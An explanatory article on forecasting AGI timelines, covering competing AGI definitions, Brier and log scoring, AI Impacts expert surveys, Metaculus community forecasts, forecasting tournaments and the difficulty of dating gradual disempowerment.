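# Forecasts of AGI timelines and scenarios of gradual disempowerment, and how they are scored

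## What is forecast and how a forecast is scored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive or economically valuable work. People disagree about when it will arrive, and whether it will, and a small literature tries to forecast the date. Some groups survey AI researchers or run tournaments for experienced forecasters. Others extrapolate trends in computing power or AI capabilities, and a few write detailed scenarios of the coming years. An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability, although newspapers usually report a single year. Related work describes gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society without any sudden takeover.

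Most published AGI timelines have moved earlier since 2020. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the crowd estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Language models largely drafted this review for the research organisation RAND, and people checked it. The meaning of the Metaculus dates depends on what the forecasters took AGI to be.

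### What counts as AGI

On 30 October 2025, a Metaculus page showed a crowd estimate of 17 October 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system, the subject of *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). The estimate for a "general" system was June 2033. Both estimates have since changed. The two crowds were similar in size, but their answers were more than five years apart because the definitions differed. Someone who predicted "AGI by 2027" that week might have agreed with Metaculus or sharply disagreed with it, depending on which definition they meant.

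Definitions of AGI differ in what they require AI to do. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, but doesn't specify which tasks count or how many make "most". Survey researchers prefer the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which has two meanings. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for AI that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. The research group AI Impacts uses a much stricter definition in its surveys, under which unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

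*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by the cognitive ability of a well-educated adult rather than by economic output. It divides that ability into ten domains and tests them with adapted psychometric batteries. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%, though Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the single number can mislead and prefer the full profile of domain scores. They contrast their approach with a criterion that OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered, under which AGI is an AI that can generate $100 billion. A well-marketed system could meet that criterion before a more capable one that was not for sale.

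*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) draws the strong conclusion from these conflicting definitions that AGI has no shared referent, so one system can be AGI and not AGI at once. Google DeepMind's researchers, for instance, place frontier language models at the first level of their scale, "Emerging AGI", and reserve a later level for what comes closest to most people's idea of AGI. The paper also links the companies' definitions to their roadmaps and commercial interests, though the link to commercial interests is more of an inference than the incompatibility, which is plain from the definitions themselves.

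The problem became practical on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to the headline of International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026), OpenAI said the model marked the beginning of the "AGI era". A day later, Bauschard's *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026) pointed out that the company had not officially declared AGI. Its president, Greg Brockman, had said it was not unreasonable to believe that the era had begun. That is a claim about history, and it doesn't mention any test that Astra passed. A forecaster who had predicted "AGI by 2026" could now claim to have won, and anyone who had bet against it could reasonably refuse to pay.

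To prevent such quarrels, forecasting sites write resolution criteria, the rules that decide in advance whether a question came out yes or no. Metaculus has four for its "general AI" question, and a single unified system must meet them all. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces the wording as it stood in March 2026. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to identify it as a machine. It must be able to direct a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, and it must average at least 90% on a broad set of exam-style questions. It must also score 90% on a set of coding problems, a requirement that appears in full in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market. Manifold's copy also requires at least 75% on every subject in the exam set, which the March 2026 wording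 does not, so even written rules can change.

Forecasting questions that anyone can settle tend to be narrower than what people wanted to know. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises the Metaculus definition as both too strict and too lax. The model car requirement makes it too strict, because robotics lags behind and an AI could do remote office work long before it could build anything. The definition is also too lax, because none of its four criteria covers long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system might satisfy them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

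### Capability, deployment and transformation

Two people who share a definition of AGI can still be forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three such events. Capability begins when some system can do the work, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when firms and public bodies have built that ability into widely used products and routines. Societal transformation starts when the effects become measurable at scale, in productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

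The gap between adopting a technology and seeing its economic effects can be long. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch), and a sufficiently capable AI might help to deploy itself, so the lag for electricity is a poor guide to how long the lag for AI will be.

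Survey respondents switch between these targets, sometimes without noticing. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median date for HLMI was 2047, while the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116. 80,000 Hours finds the 69-year gap hard to explain, since an occupation is only a set of tasks. People answering the second question may have pictured a world in which machines could do everything but some humans still worked, for example as priests, which would make it partly a forecast of deployment. A respondent to the expert survey in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) noticed a similar ambiguity, pointing out that AI that "matches or outperforms" people at valuable tasks could mean either AI able to do so or AI already doing so in the economy.

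### Distributions, dates and stories

Once the target is fixed, a forecaster states a belief about it. In February 2025 the crowd forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) gave a 25% chance of arrival by October 2026, 50% by April 2030 (the median) and 75% by April 2038. The distribution is skewed to the right, as AGI timelines usually are. Going from 25% to 50% takes three and a half years, and going from 50% to 75% takes eight.

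In a lopsided distribution, the median can be far from the mode, the single most likely date. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029, 9% in 2030 and 8% in 2031, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later decades and "never". The mode is 2028, but the median is the end of 2031. If AGI has not arrived by the start of 2029, that does not refute the forecast, which gave only a 22% chance of arrival by then.

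Conditional forecasts apply only if a stated condition holds, such as the absence of any deliberate slowdown. If governments impose a slowdown, nobody can score a forecast with that condition. Sarma and colleagues want more conditional forecasts because an official cannot tell from an unconditional probability of 20% which decisions would raise or lower it.

A scenario, by contrast, describes one path in detail. AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is an example. Detail makes a path more vivid but less likely to come true in full. A story of five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has about a 33% chance of coming true in full, and with twenty such steps the chance is about 1%. A scenario will therefore almost certainly be wrong somewhere, even when its writers understand the subject, and its grader has to judge which errors matter. The date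 in a scenario also doesn't reveal its writers' median estimate, because they may have chosen the path they thought most likely or simply one they wanted readers to take seriously.

### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule turns a forecast probability and the outcome into a number, because a forecast of 70% is not simply right or wrong once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability given and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores.

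| Probability given | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 1.61 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.91 |

If the event happens, the forecaster at 70% scores far better than the one at 20% under either rule. The two rules differ in how heavily they penalize confident errors. A Brier score can never exceed 1, so a failed forecast at 99.9% scores only slightly worse than one at 99%. Under the log score, which has no upper limit, it scores worse by 2.3. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

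Published scores can be hard to compare because conventions vary. Glenn Brier's original 1950 formula gives scores from 0 to 2. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) uses that formula but notes that many people now halve the result. Metaculus leaves the minus sign out of the log score, so its scores are negative and higher is better.

Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a rule that is not proper, in which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the correct outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, an honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average, but a dishonest forecast of 5% scores 0.80. The Brier score, where lower is better, removes this incentive to misstate beliefs. If a forecaster believes *b* and states *p*, the expected score is *b*(1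 − *b*) + (*p* − *b*)². The first term is the uncertainty of the event itself and does not depend on *p*. The second is zero only when *p* equals *b*.

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because an event given a well-judged 80% chance still fails to happen one time in five. Over many questions, a grader can measure calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will occur. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Where it rains on a third of days, someone who forecasts a 33% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

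### Scoring a date that has not come

There is no such series of questions for AGI, because it would happen only once, and under most of the definitions that forecasters use it has not happened yet. Metaculus can score a probability distribution over dates by taking the logarithm of the forecaster's probability density at the true date, but only once that date is known. Its "general AI" question is scheduled to resolve on 24 December 2199.

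In the meantime, a grader can score forecasts for particular years. Suppose one forecaster gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of a certain year, another gave it 2%, and the year passed without it. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.0004, and their log scores are 0.11 and 0.02. The second forecaster did better, but an observer who had trusted the two equally should now favour the second by only 52 to 48. If both gave the same odds for each new year, it would take about 27 years without AGI for the evidence to favour the second by ten to one. If AGI had arrived in the first year, the evidence would have favoured the first forecaster by five to one.

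A question such as "AGI before 2030?" can resolve yes on any day but no only at the end, which also complicates scoring. Metaculus averages scores over the time forecasts stand. If the average stopped at an early yes, a forecaster could gain an advantage by starting near 100% and lowering the forecast later. The site therefore assigns a score of zero to each day between an early resolution and the planned closing date.

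A year without AGI provides little evidence about the accuracy of a forecast, so graders look for other evidence, such as forecasts of intermediate milestones. These might be a score on a named test or the amount AI companies will spend. Milestone questions resolve within months, and there are many of them to score, unlike the single question of when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues propose regular tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. It is disputed whether skill at forecasting milestones carries over to forecasting AGI.

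Graders can score a dated scenario by computing a pace ratio, which is the actual rate of change divided by the rate the scenario predicted. If a scenario predicts that a measure will rise by 20 points in a year and it rises by 13, the ratio is 0.65. Graders of AI 2027 have used this method, and the overall ratio depends on which measures they pick and how they average them.

Audits compare old predictions with what happened. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala audited 95 AI timeline predictions and, according to Sarma and colleagues, could not distinguish the experts' forecasts from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had already failed. Many of the old predictions were informal and had vague targets, which limits what any audit can learn from them.

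### A change without a date

Gradual disempowerment is harder to date than AGI. The term means that people lose influence over society's main systems, such as the economy and the state, through many small steps in which AI replaces human work and judgement, without a coordinated seizure of power. Influence comes in degrees, and people can lose it over one system while keeping it over another. For example, machines might do most of the paid work in a country whose voters could still remove a government. The loss may be relative, so that people's share of influence shrinks while their living standards hold or even rise, or absolute, so that they lose the means to meet their own needs. An absolute loss could come decades after a relative one, or never. A forecaster could still give a probability that wages will fall below a fifth of national income by 2040, and the forecast could be given a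 Brier score that year. But the threshold would be arbitrary, a society might cross it and come back, and a different threshold would give a different date.

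## Expert surveys and the Metaculus questions

AI Impacts first surveyed machine learning researchers about AI timelines in 2016, and repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the series the largest and longest-running of its kind. Metaculus has collected forecasts on its two AGI questions since 2020. In both cases, hundreds of separate forecasts have to be combined into one curve, and the resulting date depends on how they are combined, who answered and how the questions were worded.

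### Who answers the surveys

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading academic venues. In 2022 it drew on two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added four more venues, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. Respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest, so adding venues does not explain why the 2023 forecast dates were earlier.

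AI Impacts ran the latest wave of its survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate. After AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

Low response rates matter if the people who reply differ from those who don't. The rate in 2023 was 15%, and a reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who were unworried about AI had not opened the survey. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, but they could compare only observable traits, not the opinions of people who never answered. Background does seem to affect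 forecast dates. In the first three waves, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America.

The survey probably also under-represents staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to choose whom to invite. If the staff share their leaders' expectations of fast progress, including more of them would make the survey's dates earlier. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may have no particular skill at forecasting.

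### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent in these surveys gives three pairs of a year and a probability, not a full probability distribution. AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of two question wordings. Under the fixed-probabilities wording, respondents say how many years it will take until HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Under the fixed-years wording, they say how likely HLMI is by set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years after the survey.

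AI Impacts then fits a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a lopsided curve over positive numbers, with a density proportional to *t*^(*k*−1)·e^(−*t*/*θ*), where *t* is the number of years from the survey, *k* sets the shape and *θ* sets the scale. Adjusting *k* and *θ* generally cannot make the curve match all three points exactly, so it only approximates the person's answers. AI Impacts averages the respondents' cumulative curves year by year, and the survey's headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

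That date differs from both the typical respondent's median and the average of everyone's medians. Suppose three people have medians of 10, 20 and 200 years, and each has the simplest gamma curve (*k* = 1). The average of their medians is 77 years, but the combined curve reaches 50% after about 25. If the third person's median were 2,000 years instead, the combined date would be only about three years later. Averaging curves therefore limits how much extreme sceptics can delay the headline date, although they still make the later part of the curve rise more slowly.

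A gamma curve also starts at zero on the day of the survey and eventually reaches 100%, so it cannot represent a belief that an AI milestone has already been reached or never will be. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and pointed out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

| Wave | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
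|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The HLMI date barely moved in the six years to 2022. It then came forward by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that includes the launch of ChatGPT, and by another five years in December 2024. Some accounts, including AI Impacts' own first write-up, give the 2022 figure as 2059. Grace and colleagues tested the 2022–2023 shift among respondents who saw the fixed-probabilities wording and found it far too large to be chance. The confidence band around the 2023 curve is narrower because the sample was bigger, but individual respondents still disagreed by many decades.

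Each wave had mostly different respondents, so the table doesn't show individuals changing their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey that included some of the 2016 respondents. Their combined date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Researchers surveyed for the first time gave answers similar to those of 2016. Timelines shortened sharply in 2022 and 2023, but the 2019 survey showed little sign of this.

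### Two wordings and a gap of 69 years

In 2023, respondents who read the fixed-probabilities wording gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while those who read the fixed-years wording gave it a 50% chance within 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Grace and colleagues also got earlier dates from the fixed-probabilities wording in 2016 and 2022. One likely reason is that respondents given this wording must name a year by which HLMI is 90% likely, even if they doubt it will ever come. A sceptic given the fixed-years wording can answer that HLMI has a 30% chance of arriving within 50 years.

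The wording of the target makes a larger difference. Full automation of labour applies the test for HLMI to every occupation instead of every task. Both definitions concern whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone would adopt them, so slow adoption should not account for the 69 years between the two dates forecast in 2023.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether researchers really expected AI that does everything better than people to go mostly unused for generations. The survey's other answers suggest they did not. Its median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of HLMI. That is hard to reconcile with the survey's forecast of 69 years between HLMI and machines that can do every job.

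Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap between the HLMI and full-automation dates, but they point to differences in how the questions led up to the answer. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, shop assistants, surgeons and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the job hardest to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has read a one-sentence definition. The HLMI date is also a conditional forecast, because that question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the full-automation question did not. Still, it is hard to believe that fear of wars and disasters explains a gap of seven decades.

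For a third method, AI Impacts asked researchers what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. Extending that pace in a straight line gives a median of 19 more years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. The estimate concerns single fields, so it is at best a rough check.

The survey's dates are much less trustworthy than the changes in them between waves. Rewording a question can move the answer by 17 or even 69 years, while the HLMI date has moved by at most 13 years between two waves. The changes don't always agree either. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for full automation moved 28 years later while the HLMI date moved one year earlier. Grace (2022) acknowledged in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that quoting only the HLMI date biases the picture because it leaves out the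 answers about labour.

Polls with looser definitions get much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, which defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. The sample is small, and some of the difference from 2042 comes from the definition, which doesn't require a machine to do every task or to work more cheaply than people.

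AI Impacts also asks about loss of human control, without specifying a date. In the 2024 wave, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, up from 5% a year earlier. Portfolio reports a mean of 18.3%. The question combines extinction with disempowerment and doesn't distinguish sudden from gradual loss of control, so the answers can't be read as forecasts of gradual disempowerment.

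### Which milestones came early and which came late

AI Impacts also asks about narrower tasks, and some of the forecast dates have now passed. A task counts as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it within a year if it chose to. This standard is generous, because a task that a company's system first performs in 2023 may have counted as feasible since 2022. The 2016 forecasts below come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), AI Impacts' paper on the first wave of its survey.

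| Milestone | 50% date in the 2016 wave | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | about 2020 | Slightly early: the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | about 2022 | Late: no robot matched that speed by then |
| Write simple Python programs from a specification | about 2024 | Early: OpenAI's Codex did this in 2021 |
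| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | About three years early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | about 2050 | About 25 years early |

The Putnam is a notoriously difficult mathematics exam for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human scored 90. A 50% date should be too late about half the time, so a few early arrivals would not discredit the forecasts, but the Putnam forecast of 34 years was off by 25, which is a serious error. The respondents expected robots to handle cloth too soon and badly underestimated progress in language and mathematics.

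Later surveys mostly did not correct these errors. Grace and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 tasks from 2016 had later dates in the newer surveys and only three had earlier ones. This is partly an artefact, because AI Impacts kept all the old tasks on the list, even those its own staff thought AI could already do, and the gamma curve can only give future dates. Dates for tasks that AI had already mastered are therefore better evidence about the questionnaire than about the researchers. The high-school essay, for example, still had a future date in October 2023, seven months after the release of GPT-4.

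Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks in both surveys and later for the other 11. The average shift was one year, much smaller than the 13-year shift for HLMI. Respondents in 2023 gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician, and download and fine-tune a language model without help. Coding agents were already doing much of the software work by 2026, so these dates also look somewhat late, although nobody appears to have run the survey's exact tests.

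The 2023 respondents' largest miss may be in mathematics. VentureBeat lists their estimates as 22 years until AI can prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and 27 years, or about 2050, until it can solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, including a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the prize problems.

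It is not yet clear how many of these results will hold up. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that OpenAI says the others could contain errors. Even when a proof passes the check, mathematicians must still confirm that the formal statement expresses the result they care about. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, requires publication and then two years of general acceptance, so it could not recognise a solution from September 2026 before late 2028. There is a good case that the milestone about publishable theorems was reached some 19 years early, but the prize problem should for now be scored as "claimed".

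### The Metaculus questions

Unlike the surveys, the Metaculus questions have written rules. For the "weakly general" question, a single system must pass a text-only Turing test of the kind used for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. It must score at least 90% on a set of sentences in which a pronoun's meaning depends on common sense. It must reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, working from images of the pages and having seen fewer than ten such exams in training. It must also learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms of the first level within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. The system must be unified enough to explain its answers, for example, or report on its progress in the game.

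AI has met some of the Metaculus criteria in substance. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, well above the 600 or so that marked the 75th percentile when Metaculus wrote the question. GPT-4 may still fail the criterion as written, because its training data covered much of the internet and surely included more than ten SAT papers. The Turing test criterion has a similar problem. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations, but the Loebner Prize, which the question refers to, lapsed after 2019. *Montezuma's Revenge* is a greater obstacle, because the first programs to master it needed far more than 100 hours of play and could do nothing else.

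AI has most clearly met the exam requirement of the "general AI" question. OpenAI's o1 models averaged above 90% on that exam set in 2024. The two-hour Turing test with expert judges is much harder than a five-minute chat, and assembling the model Ferrari still requires a robot.

### What a moving median shows

Like AI Impacts, Metaculus averages people's probability distributions, but it gives newer forecasts more weight. It keeps only each person's latest forecast, numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest, and weights the *n*th in proportion to e^√*n*. With 1,800 forecasts on a question, the newest 60 or so carry half the total weight. A few dozen people forecasting after a product launch can therefore move the "community forecast" a long way, even if the other 1,700 have not changed their minds.

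The Metaculus median forecast for the arrival of general AI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to April 2030 in February 2025. It then rose to June 2033 by the end of October 2025, and was October 2032 in a copy of Metaculus' question list from 26 July 2026. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved ten months later, from October 2027 to August 2028, so the expected wait did not get shorter over those nine months.

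Good forecasters should change their minds when they learn something, so a change alone doesn't show that a forecast was poor. But they should not be able to predict the direction of their next change, because if they could, they should have made it already. A median date that moves 40 years earlier in less than five years therefore counts against the 2020 crowd, which either reacted too slowly to what it knew or was confident about the wrong things. This doesn't prove that the 2025 crowd was right. The newer forecast draws on more evidence, but no one can score either forecast until the question resolves, and a crowd that overreacts to each new model would produce a similar chart.

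Shifts to a later median date have to be interpreted differently, because the median moves later as time passes without the event, even if forecasters learn nothing else. In February 2025, the crowd gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2026. If it has not arrived by then, the new median is halfway through the remaining 75%, at the date by which the old forecast gave a 62.5% chance. That date is roughly 2033 or 2034. The July 2026 median of October 2032 is slightly earlier, so the shift from 2030 is no larger than the passage of time alone would produce. The crowd did lose some confidence in an early arrival during 2025, when the median reached June 2033 within eight months, but it had regained a little by the following summer.

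## Forecasting tournaments and panels

Organisers of forecasting tournaments and panels usually choose their participants and reward them for accuracy. By contrast, anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and researchers who answer AI Impacts' surveys face no penalty for being wrong. Many of the questions in tournaments and panels resolve within a year or two.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

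The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change or pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people with top records in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-range geopolitical questions.

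The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. They last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to questions about existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good near-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. FRI rewarded participants both for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so a persuasive argument that misled its readers should earn nothing.

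By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst participant groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the tournament's third percentile.

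Individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions suited these algorithms because they concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but even the median did not beat trend extrapolation.

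Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what happened.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

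Forecasters predicted a score for each of the three benchmark questions, so the percentages are presumably the probability they gave to a score at least as high as the one AI achieved. A well-calibrated forecaster would give such outcomes about 50% on average. The experts' 43.5% for QuALITY is therefore not much of an error, but the superforecasters' figures for MATH and MMLU are poor.

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84. An uninformed forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The log scores, 3.8 and 2.5, separate the groups more clearly. An observer who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the experts by almost four to one, at least on this subject.

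For the Olympiad question, FRI asked in which year AI would win gold, so the question could resolve by mid-2025 only if AI had already won. Any set of early-resolving questions of this type will contain too many underestimates of AI progress.

The experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

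More of the questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, and if he doesn't, 0.0001 and 0.008.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 forecasters around the start of 2025 on where AI would stand at the end of that year. It recruited them mainly through social media and its own newsletter, and they were not representative of expert opinion. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would have extremely bad consequences. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, wrote up the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027.

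| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Outcome against forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 higher |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points lower |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points higher |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points higher |
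| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points higher |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.9 times as high |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | less than a third |

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the news, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. These errors largely cancelled out in the combined figure.

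Defects in the benchmark may partly explain the overestimate for SWE-bench Verified. When Epoch AI scored the survey, it thought flawed problems were too rare to account for the gap. But in a February 2026 audit, OpenAI found tests that reject correct solutions in at least 82 of the 500 problems, so models may have solved more problems than they were credited with.

Forecasters were furthest off on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Forecasters could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the revenue intervals contained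 it, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

The risk questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same change for model autonomy, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a person would have scored by answering 50% every time. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, during the year, so that question had no result.

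Epoch AI attributes the weapons error mainly to forecasters' doubts that a chatbot could give useful help to people with little training. Some forecasters also thought OpenAI would avoid reporting a higher rating because it would attract scrutiny. When a question depends on a company's assessment of itself, forecasters also have to predict how the company will behave.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

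FRI began a larger and longer exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. The first three surveys drew 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The experts are computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. FRI plans to survey them every month for at least three years and to repeat old questions, so it can see whether individuals change their minds. It pays experts $2,000 a year, plus prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules.

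AI company staff are under-represented among FRI's respondents, as they probably are in AI Impacts' surveys. Employees of the top AI labs were 18% of the people FRI invited but 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, were over-represented, at 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences and found that the main results barely changed.

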